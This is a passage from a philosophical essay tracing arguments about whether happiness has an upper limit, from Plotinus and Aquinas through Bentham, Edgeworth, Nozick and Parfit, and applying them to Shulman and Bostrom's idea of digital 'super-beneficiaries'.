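In chapter 8 the objector suggests that memory keeps past happiness present. Plotinus asks what the happy man is supposed to remember. If he remembers wisdom he gained earlier, and is wiser as a result, he is happier because he is a better man now. If he remembers old pleasures, he must be dissatisfied with what he has. Plotinus finds nothing pleasant in recalling yesterday's excellent dinner, and thinks it even sillier to recall one from ten years ago. When the objector then mentions memories of beautiful things, Plotinus says that only a man with no beauty in his present life would need them.

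Epicurus took comfort on his last day from remembering his discoveries, which shows that memory can do more than this. A happy memory also doesn't have to make up for something missing in the present. A woman who is content with her life may still enjoy thinking about her first teacher, and because she enjoys it now, her enjoyment meets Plotinus's demand that happiness be present. He can exclude it only because he has already identified happiness with contemplation.

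The last objection, that a long life contains more good deeds, probably comes from Aristotle's school. In an essay collection reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Miira Tuominen shows that the commentator Aspasius thought happiness requires a complete life because a happy person has to do as much good as possible, including good to others. Zamora Calvo notes that Plotinus used Aspasius's commentaries in his classes.

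Plotinus repeats that we cannot build happiness out of past deeds, because they no longer exist. He adds that people who take no part in public life can be happier than those who do. He argues that the good a wise man gets from acting comes from what he is, not from what he does. A wicked man may save his country as effectively as a sage, and everyone benefits equally whoever saves it.

The example shows that a good result does not prove good character, but it does not show that the result adds nothing to a good rescuer's happiness. If a sage tries to save her city and fails, many people would think she has lost more than her fellow citizens' gratitude. Plotinus must say that her happiness is unaffected, since her inner activity was the same as if she had succeeded.

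Plotinus did not conclude that good deeds are unimportant. Brisson points out that he took in orphans, settled disputes between citizens, and expected a sage to practise the ordinary civic virtues. Plotinus thought these deeds express happiness but do not constitute it, so doing more of them does not make a person happier.

### Aquinas on sharing a perfect good

About a thousand years later, the theologian Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274) discussed the happiness of people in heaven, who see God, in the article of his *Summa Theologiae* entitled *Whether one man can be happier than another*. He begins, as he usually does, with arguments for the view he will reject.

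The first argument comes from the parable of the vineyard, in which every labourer receives the same penny. According to the second, happiness is the supreme good, and nothing can surpass what is supreme. The third uses Aristotle's idea that happiness is perfect and sufficient. Someone who lacks a good that he could have is not happy, because his desire is not at rest. If he lacks no such good, there can be no greater good, so nobody can be happier than he is.

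Aquinas answers that "happiness" covers both the good that people enjoy and their enjoyment of it. The good is God, who is the same for everyone in heaven, so in this respect nobody's happiness is greater than anyone else's. But one person may be better disposed to enjoy God than another, and the more a person enjoys God, the happier they are.

Two people at the same concert can differ in this way. The quartet plays without a mistake, and both listeners hear every note, but one has a better ear and knows more about music, so she takes in more. A fifth player would not help the other listener, because he lacks nothing that the quartet could supply. His own capacity limits his enjoyment.

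This allows Aquinas to answer the third argument. Everyone in heaven has the infinite good that contains all the others, so nobody there lacks any good, and adding other goods does not make anyone happier. He quotes Augustine, who says that a man who knows God and other things is happy only because he knows God. Aquinas still accepts that some people are happier than others.

Aquinas can also keep Plato's rule that nothing is the good if an addition would improve it, because the rule applies to God, whom nothing could improve, and not to a particular person's enjoyment of God, which could be greater. Aristotle could not draw this distinction because he identified the good with happiness itself, so he had to explain how some people could be happier than others.

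It may still seem odd to call someone perfectly happy if another person is happier. Stenberg (2016), in *Aquinas on Happiness*, explains that "perfect" describes the kind of activity, not each instance of it. Knowing and enjoying God is the best thing a human being can do, and some people do it better than others. Aquinas thinks, for example, that Peter, the first pope, is happier in heaven than Linus, the second, because he deserves a greater reward. Peter will become even happier when he gets his body back and more of his friends arrive. If other goods add nothing to happiness, his body and his friends must make him happier by improving his enjoyment of God.

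Aquinas thinks people can have only imperfect happiness on earth. As Stenberg reads him, one person there can be happier than another because their activities are better, they enjoy them more, or their happiness lasts longer. On this reading, Aquinas lets duration count, while Plotinus did not. In heaven, duration doesn't make one person happier than another, since everyone there enjoys God without end.

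In heaven, happiness is limited only by each person's capacity to enjoy God. Linus has reached the best good there is, but he can enjoy it only as far as his own capacity allows. A being with a greater capacity could be happier than Linus or Peter while enjoying the same good.

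## From Hobbes to the utility monster: happiness without a ceiling

Aquinas thought that human desire comes fully to rest only in heaven. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) concluded that happiness in this life cannot be a state of rest, and he gave up the idea of a final aim. Bentham later treated happiness as a sum, and the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth (1845–1926) worked out how to distribute the world's resources among people to make that sum as large as possible.

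### Hobbes and restless desire

In "Of the Difference of Manners", the eleventh chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes writes that happiness does not consist in "the repose of a mind satisfied". He denies that there is any utmost aim or greatest good of the kind the old moral philosophers described, because a man whose desires have ended can no more live than one whose senses and imagination have stopped. He defines happiness as a continual progress from one desire to the next, in which getting one thing is only a step towards getting another.

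Callicles had also compared a man without desires to a stone, but Hobbes has a different explanation of why people keep wanting more. They want to be sure of satisfying their future desires as well as their present ones, so they seek "power after power" until they die. Hobbes says that they do not always hope for a stronger pleasure. A man might be content with moderate power and still need more to protect what he has. Kings secure their power with laws at home and wars abroad, and then start to want fame, ease or admiration.

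Hobbes's argument works best against the view that happiness is having nothing left to want. It is weaker against Aristotle, for whom the final aim is an activity. A violinist who loves playing already has what she wants when she plays. She will want to play again tomorrow, but not because today's playing was a step towards something else.

Hobbes's point about security also allows for a limit, since if people seek more power mainly because others threaten them, someone who was completely safe might have enough. Hobbes denies that there is a last aim, but he does not say here how to tell whether one person is happier than another, whereas Bentham supplied a way to measure happiness.

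### Bentham's sum

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham lists what makes a pleasure more or less valuable to the person who has it: its intensity, its duration, how certain it is, and how soon it will come. To judge an act, he also considers whether its pleasures are likely to lead to more pleasures, and whether pains are likely to follow. He then adds up the pleasures, subtracts the pains, and repeats this for everyone affected.

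Bentham gives no formula for combining intensity with duration, but the simplest is to multiply them. Suppose a contented woman who is in no pain is deciding whether to go to a concert:

- The music will give her pleasure of strength 4 for two hours, which is worth 8.
- There is an even chance that friends will come home with her and talk for three hours, at strength 2. This is worth half of 6, or 3.
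- She will certainly be tired for three hours the next morning, at strength 1, which costs her 3.

The concert is worth 8 to her. If her neighbour comes too and feels every part of it twice as strongly, it is worth 16 to him and 24 in total.

Almost every step of this calculation contradicts an ancient school's belief. The woman was already free from pain, so Epicurus would say that the music only varies her pleasure. Bentham counts all the pleasure from the music as gain, and would count twice as much if it were twice as intense or lasted twice as long. Epicurus, the Stoics and Plotinus denied that time increases happiness. The conversation with friends adds to a total that was already good, so by Plato's rule that total was not the good. The neighbour gains more than the woman because he feels more, whereas the Stoics thought that even Zeus was no happier than a human sage.

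Bentham removes the reason for expecting happiness to have a limit, because the idea of a sum includes no maximum. But he does not prove that happiness is unlimited, since human nerves may allow only so much intensity and human lives are short.

He defends the method by saying that people already use it. Everyone agrees, for example, that an estate is worth more to someone who will hold it for longer. This is true, but a Stoic could agree, because the Stoics thought land and money have a value that can be greater or smaller. They denied only that this value is part of happiness.

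Bentham adds that nobody considers the intensity of pleasure when pricing an estate, because the pleasure an estate gives depends on who uses it. Edgeworth built his theory on such differences between people.

### Edgeworth and the capacity for pleasure

In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), reprinted with small changes in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth defines the greatest happiness as the largest possible total of pleasure, counting how many people enjoy it, how much and for how long. He says one person has a greater *capacity for happiness* than another if the first gets more pleasure from the same means, chiefly wealth, and also gains more pleasure from the same increase in means.

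He assumes that we can measure pleasures and compare them between people, and that each further increase in a person's means brings less pleasure than the one before. He then imagines giving everyone just enough wealth to reach the zero point of happiness and handing out the rest in small amounts. The first amount goes to someone with the highest capacity for pleasure, because it does the most good there. The next goes to another person with the same capacity. As these people grow richer, each further amount does them less good, until it would do more for someone with the next highest capacity. People with equal capacities therefore end up with equal means, but "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means".

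Suppose Ann's pleasure is the square root of the number of coins she has, and Ben gets twice as much pleasure as Ann from the same number of coins. If they share 100 coins equally, Ann has about 7.1 units of pleasure and Ben about 14.1, for a total of 21.2. The total is greatest, at about 22.4, when Ben has 80 coins and Ann has 20. Giving Ben all 100 coins produces a total of only 20, because his last few coins add less to his pleasure than they would to Ann's.

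Edgeworth's conclusion follows from his assumptions, but he has little evidence about who has the greater capacity for happiness. He argues that the higher pleasures are on the whole the most pleasurable, so the people most apt to enjoy them tend to be capable of the most happiness. He then finds a utilitarian basis for the privileges of humans over animals, of "civilised" people over "savage" ones, and of the well-born, the talented and men. He quotes a couplet on men's greater capacity, in which women's passions are like moonlight beside sunlight. He admits that some of these differences are assumed, not established, but he still suggests giving extra votes to people with a greater capacity for happiness.

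He also puts limits on inequality. Refined pleasures cannot make up for severe physical hardship, so in a famine even people with unequal capacities should receive equal shares.

Edgeworth also recognises that a person who has more pleasure in total may gain less from additional wealth. Some people might get more pleasure from a bare minimum than others could get from any fortune. If wealth beyond the minimum did little for them, it should go to the others, even though the others are less happy. An Epicurean sage content with bread and water would receive very little, because nothing more could improve his condition.

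For most people, however, Edgeworth sees no such ceiling. He thinks it possible, but unlikely, that beyond some point greater means would bring only pain. In a passage reproduced in *Hedonimetry*, he imagines an instrument that draws a line showing a person's pleasure from moment to moment. The line can spring up "towards infinity", and the area under it is the quantity of happiness. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, argues that later economists, starting with Joseph Schumpeter, kept Edgeworth's mathematical tools but dropped the utilitarianism that unified his system.

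### Nozick's monster

The American philosopher Robert Nozick accepted that Edgeworth's kind of conclusion follows from utilitarianism, and used it as an objection to the theory. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines "utility monsters", who gain enormously more from any sacrifice others make than those others lose. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to give up everything for them, which Nozick thinks is unacceptable.

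According to Barabo, the utility monster case is so disturbing because what is best for the monster also produces the greatest total happiness. Utilitarianism is supposed to be altruistic, yet it would require the monster to be completely selfish and everyone else to destroy themselves for its benefit.

Nozick has to suppose that the monster keeps gaining happiness from further resources, however many it already has. If Ben could enjoy nothing beyond his first thirty coins, the other seventy should go to Ann, however intensely he enjoyed the thirty. Nozick does not argue that a being with no such limit is possible. He doesn't need to if he only wants to show that utilitarians judge a possible case wrongly, but the example is then no evidence that happiness has no limit. A reader who finds the result unacceptable can also accept that happiness has no limit and instead reject the rule that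 we should maximise the total.

### Parfit's reply

The British philosopher Derek Parfit answered Nozick in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he called the monster "a deep impossibility", and restated his answer in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (2004). He argues that giving all of humanity's resources to one being would produce the greatest total only if its life were millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's. He thinks we cannot imagine such a life "even in the dimmest way", and so cannot use it to test a moral principle.

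If Ben had ten times Ann's capacity instead of twice, total happiness would be greatest if he got about 99 of the 100 coins. But if he shared the world's wealth with eight billion people like Ann, he would need nearly 900,000 times her capacity to get 99 per cent of it. This supports Parfit's claim about a single monster. Monsters in a large group would each need far less capacity. If eight billion beings with ten times Ann's capacity shared the world's wealth with eight billion people like her, they would together get 99 per cent of it, and such beings are much easier to imagine.

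Parfit's point about imagination is also open to doubt. Nobody can picture a polygon with a million sides, but we can still work out the sum of its angles. Utilitarians can likewise work out what their theory would require if the monster existed. And even if no human can imagine the monster's life, the limit may be on human imagination and not on happiness, just as an oyster could not imagine a human life.

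Parfit thought that a vast population could also be a utility monster, and he did not want to protect utilitarianism from every objection of this kind. He describes an outcome, *Z*, in which an enormous number of people have lives barely worth living. They never suffer, but all they have is "muzak and potatoes". Because there are so many of them, *Z* contains more total happiness than a world of ten billion people with excellent lives, just as a huge heap of bottles with one drop of milk in each might hold the most milk. We can imagine *Z* by imagining one such life and then supposing that there are very many.

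A limit on individual happiness would not prevent this. Even if nobody could be happier than an Epicurean sage, two sages would together have twice the happiness of one, and the total could keep growing as long as the population did.

### Raz on aims that can be fully met

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz brought back a kind of limit in chapter 9 of *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He calls a moral principle *satiable* if people can meet its demands so completely that nothing could satisfy it further. Edward explains in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?* (2022) that Raz thinks the principle of making people happy is satiable and the principle of maximising pleasure is not. Raz criticises utilitarians for interpreting the first principle as if it were the second.

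The distinction shows that caring about happiness does not commit anyone to wanting ever more of it. A mother who wants her son to be happy may feel that she has what she wanted once he is, without hoping that he will become twice as happy.

But such an aim can be satiable in two ways, as Huseby (2017) points out about autonomy in *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*. The valuable thing itself may have a maximum, as freedom from coercion does, or the principle may set only a threshold. Nielsen (2019), in *Sufficiency and Satiable Values*, builds a theory of justice on the first kind of limit. If happiness is only a threshold, as Antiochus thought, a happy person could still be better off.

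Huseby also gives an example that helps Raz. Extra vitamin D would give a perfectly nourished man a tan, but it would not make him any better nourished. Raz could similarly say that another pleasure gives a happy person more pleasure but not more happiness. But the man may still be glad of his tan, so the example does not show that what lies beyond the limit has no value.

Thomas Hurka's *Satisficing and Substantive Values* discusses Michael Slote's case of someone who has had a good lunch and is not hungry, but would enjoy a free chocolate bar. It seems absurd to say that this person acts wrongly by not fetching one, or that a bystander must fetch it for them. Hurka concludes that nobody has a duty to raise anyone's pleasure or contentment above a reasonable level, though he does not find it plausible to stop at "enough" when the good is something like knowledge or achievement. This limits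 duty but not happiness, since the chocolate would still make the person a little happier, whereas Epicurus denied that such an extra pleasure could increase happiness at all.

Edward objects that Raz contradicts himself. In a later article, Raz imagines a lifeguard who can save either three swimmers or two others. Raz says the lifeguard has reason to save all five, and should save the three because that comes closer to saving everyone. Edward argues that if we can have reason to do the impossible, Raz cannot insist that every fundamental principle is satiable. But the aim of saving all five is satiable, since two lifeguards could fully meet it. It is out of reach only in these circumstances, whereas nobody could ever complete the aim of producing as much pleasure as possible. Raz has a harder problem in generalizing from one example to all of morality. He admits that he can support his claim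 about every fundamental principle only by showing that one popular candidate is satiable.

### Annas on maximising

Annas thinks that the ancients were not trying to get as much happiness as they could. In a passage from *The Morality of Happiness* (1993), quoted in *The ancients in New York* (2011), she explains why ancient ethics, with one marginal exception, has no theory of rational choice as maximising. Maximising is rational if the aim is to produce a good state of affairs, but the ancients did not think of ethics as producing states of affairs, so they had no reason to conclude that they should maximise.

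Her later essay on happiness as achievement develops the contrast. If happiness were a good state, someone else could in principle put me in it. But nobody else can live my life well for me. The violinist wants to play well, and a machine that filled her house with more music would not help her play better.

Hedonists fall on both sides of this difference. In the draft *Epicurus on pleasure and happiness*, Annas stresses that Epicurus was a hedonist who nevertheless took ethics to be about a person's final good. Bentham was a hedonist too, but he asked how much pleasure there is. In *Intelligent Virtue* (extracts appear in *On Julia Annas's conception of happiness*, 2021), Annas says that for about two hundred years philosophers have found it deeply unlikely that virtue has any part in happiness, and she cites Bentham as an example.

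Annas also doubts that we can measure the happiness of a life. She describes a survey that asked people to choose a face, from very smiling to very frowning, to show how happy their lives were. Someone who has just won the Nobel Prize and lost her family in a car crash has no sensible answer, and Annas thinks it would be absurd for her to choose the neutral face. The example is a good objection to the survey, but Bentham could reply that the crash far outweighs the prize, so she should choose a face close to the most frowning one.

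Annas explains well why the ancients did not assume that more is always better, but her explanation does not show that one happy life cannot be better than another. The violinist is not trying to produce as much music as possible, yet she can play better this year than last, and someone else may play better than she does. Aristotle did not treat happiness as a quantity to maximise either, but he still thought that some people are happier than others and that god is happier than any of them.

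Her argument also concerns a person deciding how to live. But a doctor deciding which of two patients should get her only dose of medicine may need to know which would benefit more, even if neither patient has ever thought of happiness as an amount.

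## What the ancient limits imply for super-beneficiaries

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that engineers may one day be able to build digital minds that resemble Nozick's imaginary utility monster. They assume that digital minds, which run on computers, could be conscious. Because "monster" is an insult, they instead use the term *super-beneficiary*, which they define as "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources".

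Super-beneficiaries are defined by how efficiently they turn resources into happiness. A digital mind that was exactly as happy as a contented human, but needed a thousandth of the resources, would be a super-beneficiary. The ancient limits concern only how happy a being can be, so they can rule out some of the ways in which digital minds might outdo humans, but not super-beneficiaries altogether.

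### Nine paths to superhuman welfare

Shulman and Bostrom describe nine of these ways. Software is quick to copy, so a few digital minds could become a vast population within a human lifetime (*reproductive capacity*). Digital minds may also have a lower *cost of living*. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Because computer hardware is much faster than neurons, a digital mind might experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year (*subjective speed*).

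Other paths concern pleasure. Designers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that wear down human pleasures, so that a digital mind spent far more of its time enjoying itself (*hedonic skew*). It might also feel pleasures stronger than any human brain can produce (*hedonic range*). The evidence for this comes from evolution. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, whereas no single meal or mating adds nearly as many. Natural selection would therefore have favored making our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, and engineers would not have to copy this imbalance.

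If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a digital mind could have desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as the desire that at least fourteen stars exist (*inexpensive preferences*). It might also want things more strongly than humans do (*preference strength*), although the two philosophers admit that the strength of preferences is hard to compare between different minds.

If well-being includes knowledge, virtue, friendship and achievement, digital minds might have more of these too (*objective list goods and flourishing*). Finally, very large or very small minds might turn resources into well-being more efficiently than human-sized minds, since it would be a coincidence if human size were the most efficient (*mind scale*).

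Shulman and Bostrom conclude that super-beneficiaries are possible on most of the theories of well-being now popular, though in different ways. On Aristotle's theory, they expect digital minds to flourish at least as well as humans, and probably somewhat better, but they find it "less clear" how to understand "radically superhuman flourishing".

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that reproductive capacity does not belong on the list. If digital minds outnumber humans, they may have more well-being in total, but that does not make them more efficient at producing it. The objection is fair, since copying a mind does not reduce the resources needed to run it. But if each mind also needs few resources, copying would allow the same resources to support many more happy lives.

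### What experts expected in 2025

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, and 7 professional forecasters. Most of the others were philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey asked them to suppose that someone builds the first digital mind by 2040, using machine learning, and to estimate how much of all digital minds' welfare would, ten years after that, belong to minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human.

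The median answer was 7.5 per cent, the mean was 23.1 per cent, and the most common answer was zero. Some doubters thought that ten years was too short a time, or that nobody would have a commercial reason to build such minds. Others suspected that welfare does not grow in proportion to computing power, or that "1,000 times" a human's capacity has no clear meaning. Some respondents, however, saw no reason for an upper limit and suggested that humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects.

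Epicurus and the Stoics would have agreed with those who questioned the "1,000 times" figure, at least about happiness. But the low median provides little evidence about super-beneficiaries as Shulman and Bostrom define them, because Caviola and Saad's survey defines them by capacity instead of efficiency. The survey would exclude a mind that had a human's capacity and used a thousandth of the resources, but include one that had 2,000 times the capacity and used a million times the resources, even though it would be less efficient than a human.

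The same experts' median estimate was that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans. The survey probably included too many people who already thought the subject important, as its organisers acknowledge.

### The nine paths and three schools

Epicurus, the Stoics and Aristotle wrote about humans and gods, so applying their arguments to digital minds requires inference. In the table, "open" means a path could still produce more happiness, and "blocked" means it could not make a happy mind any happier.

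| Path | Epicurus | The Stoics | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Open: more happy minds | Open: more sages | Open: more happy minds |
| Cost of living | Open | Open | Open |
| Subjective speed | Blocked | Blocked | Probably open |
| Hedonic skew | Open until all pain has gone | Blocked | Open if pleasure improves activity |
| Hedonic range | Blocked | Blocked | Open if pleasure improves activity |
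| Inexpensive preferences | Open until all pain has gone | Blocked | Blocked |
| Preference strength | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Objective goods and flourishing | Blocked, except as a means to freedom from pain and fear | Blocked once a mind is virtuous | Open |
| Mind scale | Blocked, though small minds may be cheaper | Blocked, though small minds may be cheaper | Open if larger minds contemplate better |

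All three schools allow that a mind could be a super-beneficiary through its reproductive capacity or cost of living, because neither requires it to be happier than a happy human. The schools disagree most about pleasure, time and the goods of the mind.

### Bliss beyond the human range

On Epicurus's view, a digital mind free of pain and fear would already have the greatest possible pleasure, and stronger delights would only vary that pleasure, not increase it. Knutsson (2022) defends a modern version of this idea, that no experience feels better than a completely undisturbed one. His standard for "undisturbed" is demanding, since it rules out any trace of boredom, longing, regret, effort, dissatisfaction or dozens of other unpleasant feelings.

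This helps Knutsson answer the old objection that a treat gives extra pleasure even to someone who is warm and well fed. He replies that such a person may still have been slightly bored or restless, but claims only that this possibility leaves the matter unsettled. His case also rests partly on introspection, from which we can learn little about minds built very differently from ours.

If he is right, engineers could never produce bliss above the ceiling, but they might build a mind that lived at the ceiling all the time. Hardly any human is completely undisturbed for long, so hedonic skew alone could make such a mind happier than nearly everyone, without extending its hedonic range beyond the human limit.

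Shulman and Bostrom consider whether a feeling that took up a mind's whole attention might be as intense as a feeling can be. They answer that a larger and "more conscious" mind could still contain a greater *amount* of this feeling. An Epicurean might reply that a large mind without pain is no freer from pain than a small one, just as an empty warehouse is no emptier than an empty cupboard. But the warehouse does contain more empty space, and the Epicurean has to explain why the corresponding difference between minds does not matter.

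The forum post reaches a similar limit without relying on Epicurus. Its writer doubts that some minds can feel more intense pleasure than others, because one of the best ways of comparing feelings between minds implies that every conscious mind's greatest pleasure is equally intense. A reader replied that one person's worst suffering might be 20 times as intense as her greatest pleasure, and another's 40 times, so the greatest pleasure and the worst suffering can't both be equally intense for everyone. The writer conceded that this probably defeats the simple version of the argument.

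### A thousand years in an afternoon

Subjective speed matters a great deal if happiness adds up over time. Voorhoeve describes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's modern method, in which people rate the strength of their feelings from 0 to 6 and researchers weight the ratings by time. If a human and a digital mind both average 5 for a year, but the digital mind lives through 1,000 subjective years in that time, the human scores 5 and the digital mind scores 5,000, even though it feels no better on average.

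Epicurus, the Stoics and Plotinus would all reject this result. If time adds nothing to happiness, it makes no difference whether we measure time by the calendar or by the mind's own experience. Speed could still help a mind become happy sooner. A digital mind that needed ten subjective years of philosophy to lose its fear of death could finish in under four calendar days if it ran 1,000 times faster than a human.

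Speed matters more on Aristotle's view, because he thinks happiness needs a complete life and that a happy man loses something by dying. At 1,000 times human speed, a digital mind could live through eighty years in about a month. If what matters is having time to develop and exercise one's abilities, that month might be a complete life, and another month might be worth having.

The difference affects what people may do to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect that companies might keep deleting obsolete minds and replacing them with newer ones. They suggest that minds that die young when they could have lived a long time might have an especially strong claim to life-extending resources. Epicurus would deny this claim to any mind that was already tranquil. On Voorhoeve's reading, a tranquil person wants to spend tomorrow pleasantly if she is alive, but does not want to be alive in order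 to do so, so she loses nothing by dying.

On this view, a company could make its digital minds content and then delete them painlessly whenever it liked, without making their lives any worse. Most people would find this too convenient for the company. Voorhoeve's version of the theory offers some protection, because death can still be bad for someone who would have become tranquil but has not yet done so. He also argues that tranquillity is worth more when a person reaches it by her own reasoning, so a man who is calm because he trusts a magic amulet has a good life but not the best one. The same may be true of a mind whose makers installed its contentment, so perhaps its life is not complete.

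Fast digital minds also make it harder to accept that a long happy life is no better than a short one, because the short life could contain an hour of experience and the long one a million years.

### Aristotle and superhuman flourishing

Shulman and Bostrom describe flourishing, on an Aristotelian view, as success in realising one's *telos* or essential nature. Flourishing in this sense has a maximum, since no being can realise more than the whole of its nature. A program built to sort photographs might do so perfectly, but it would be odd to conclude that it was as happy as Socrates, let alone happier. This may be why Shulman and Bostrom find radically superhuman flourishing hard to understand.

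But Aristotle also compares beings of different natures, and ranks god above humans, who tire if they contemplate for long. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital "super-achievers" who never lose motivation or concentration. If such a mind spent its time understanding the deepest truths, it would be more like Aristotle's god than any philosopher has been. Aristotle therefore gives a clearer account of superhuman happiness than Shulman and Bostrom suppose.

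Resources might also benefit such a mind more than they benefit a human. For Aristotle, external goods are only instruments, so a philosopher gains nothing from a tenth house. Caviola and Saad point out that a digital mind might expand itself just by acquiring more processors and paying for the electricity, whereas a human cannot buy a larger brain. Processors that become part of the mind could increase its power of thought, so Aristotle's limit on instruments does not clearly apply to them.

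The forum post raises a problem for digital minds that never get bored. If the best life involves a balance of different goods, such a mind might never move on from one good to the others. It might play chess forever with undiminished delight and have no friends. Aristotle would probably say that whether this matters depends on the kind of being. Humans need friends to be happy but his god does not, and a digital mind might resemble either.

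Antiochus would also accept most of the paths to becoming a super-beneficiary, since on his view a virtuous digital mind could still gain from other goods. Plotinus would deny that greater subjective speed makes a mind happier, but he would allow that a wiser mind is happier.

### A hundred minds for the price of one human

Suppose happiness has a limit, and a human needs 100 units of resources a year to reach it and stay there, while a digital mind needs 1. At the limit they are equally happy, but 100 units can support either one happy human or 100 happy digital minds. Each digital mind therefore uses resources 100 times as efficiently and is by definition a super-beneficiary.

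Suppose there are 10,000 units to share between one digital mind and 100 humans. If happiness had no limit, and every unit did 100 times as much for the digital mind as for a human, giving the digital mind everything would produce the greatest total. With the limit, the digital mind uses 1 unit and gains nothing from a second. The remaining 9,999 bring 99 humans to the limit, at 100 units each, and leave the last human one unit short. The limit therefore prevents a single happy being from absorbing everything, the prospect that made Nozick's monster alarming.

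A limit on how much each being needs does not prevent a large population from using up all the resources. Suppose there are 10,000 units to share between 5,000 digital minds, which need one unit each, and 100 humans, who need 100 each. Someone who wants as many happy beings as possible will supply the digital minds first, leaving enough for only 50 humans. If the digital minds copy themselves until there are 10,000, nothing remains for humans. Each digital mind can have enough, as Raz thought people could, but there may always be another that has nothing yet. Shulman and Bostrom warn that rapid population growth could make claims on public funds "effectively insatiable".

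A limit on happiness would make it more important to know how many digital minds there will be. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) concentrates on the number of individuals and treats the scale of their welfare as a separate question, because welfare depends on what future digital minds will be like. If every happy mind were equally happy, that question would be easier, since total happiness would depend only on the number of happy minds. Epicureans would still have to leave out any digital mind that had desires but no experiences, because they think all good and evil require sensation.

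The limit also supports a compromise that Shulman and Bostrom recommend, which is to give 99.99 per cent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. In the enormously rich economy they expect digital minds to create, this might be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything. According to the forum post, they do not properly explain this figure, and Bostrom has suggested elsewhere that people might find new and expensive ways to reach very high levels of well-being.

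Epicurus could explain why a small share might be enough. EpicureanFriends, a discussion forum, quotes him from Seneca's Letter 16: "If you live according to nature, you will never be poor." Eight billion humans who needed 100 units each would need 800 billion units in total, which is 0.01 per cent of an economy of 8 quadrillion. In an economy of that size, the compromise would give humans everything they could benefit from. New luxuries would not change this, because people who already lack nothing would be no happier for having them.

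### Whether to create more happy minds

If there is value in creating happy beings, and digital minds take fewer resources to make happy, the ancient limit on how happy one being can be gives no reason to stop at 10,000 of them. Gloor's *Tranquilism* (2017) connects an ancient limit with the ethics of creating new beings. Drawing on Buddhism and Epicurus, Gloor argues that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving to change it.

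Gloor gives the example of someone lying half-asleep in a comfortable bed at three in the morning. She learns that she could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of her life if she first walks for a minute through the cold. She will not remember any of it afterwards. If she doesn't crave the pleasure, he thinks it perfectly acceptable for her to stay in bed, since nothing is wrong with her experience.

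He also suggests that never being born is not a problem for anyone, so creating new happy beings is never valuable in itself. If this is right, it removes the reason for filling the world with contented digital minds. Together with the limit on happiness, it would answer most of the argument from super-beneficiaries, because existing minds could have enough and nobody would have to create new ones for their own sake.

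But someone can believe that nothing could improve a contented life and still think it would be good for more such lives to exist. Gloor's view also has a drawback, since he accepts that an empty world is in one sense better than one with many happy beings and a few who suffer. He adds that other reasons, such as people's goals, may outweigh this judgement.

Shulman and Bostrom object that a related view, on which we have duties only to people who already exist, would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. But according to the forum post, someone can think it neutral to create happy people without accepting this stricter view. Gloor's position, for example, gives us a reason to prevent the suffering of people who will live in 2150, but no reason to bring happy people into existence.

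### Sages made to order

The Stoics rule out more ways of being a super-beneficiary than the other schools do, but they may allow the most extreme cases. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a digital mind that begins life with extensive moral knowledge and perfect motivation to do what is right. It would remain "impeccably sinless", while every adult human has done something wrong. If it also had the unshakeable true beliefs of a sage, the Stoics would have to call it completely happy and nearly every human miserable.

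If a digital mind could be a sage, an engineer could copy it a million times and create more sages in an afternoon than the Stoics thought had ever lived. She would not have to run the copies for long, since Chrysippus held that an instant of happiness is as good as years of it. A human may consume resources for eighty years and never become wise. The digital sage would yield more happiness per unit of resources, by a factor with no obvious upper bound.

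The Stoics' best reply is that the mind in this example may have good motives and a great deal of information but still lack a sage's unshakeable beliefs. This makes digital sages harder to build, but not impossible. A Stoic might also reply that no one can manufacture wisdom, because a person has to achieve it. This reply is weaker because the Stoics thought that virtue is the same in gods and humans, and Zeus presumably did not have to struggle for his.

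Nothing could make the digital sage happier, so it would not need resources for that. Unhappy humans could not claim money as a means to happiness either, because money does not make anyone wise. Stoic happiness therefore gives little guidance about how to divide resources between the sage and these humans. The Stoics would have to decide by comparing preferred indifferents such as life and health, which come in amounts.

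Here digital minds could again have an advantage. Suppose a unit of energy gives a human one more hour of healthy life and a digital mind 100 more hours of working order. Neither becomes happier, but the digital mind gets more of what the Stoics think worth selecting, so its claim to the energy might seem stronger. But a Stoic would need another principle to conclude that it should have all the energy, namely that we should maximize the total of preferred indifferents. Cato's comparison with an archer does not support that principle, since the archer aims to shoot well, not to hit as many targets as he can.

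### No limit on suffering

Epicurus placed the limit of pleasure at the point where pain ends, but this does not show how bad pain can get. He did say that severe pain is brief. To the extent that this is true, it is because human bodies recover or die. A mind running on a computer might stay in severe pain for as long as the computer had power.

Shulman and Bostrom think engineered minds might suffer in ways completely outside human experience, and they favour measures to prevent the "ultra-efficient production of disvalue", even if humans have to give something up. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median answer was that, after ten years, digital minds would have slightly more good than bad in their lives, but 20 per cent of those who answered expected the balance to be negative. Their reasons included painful training, monotonous work, and users who did not realise that the minds could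 suffer.

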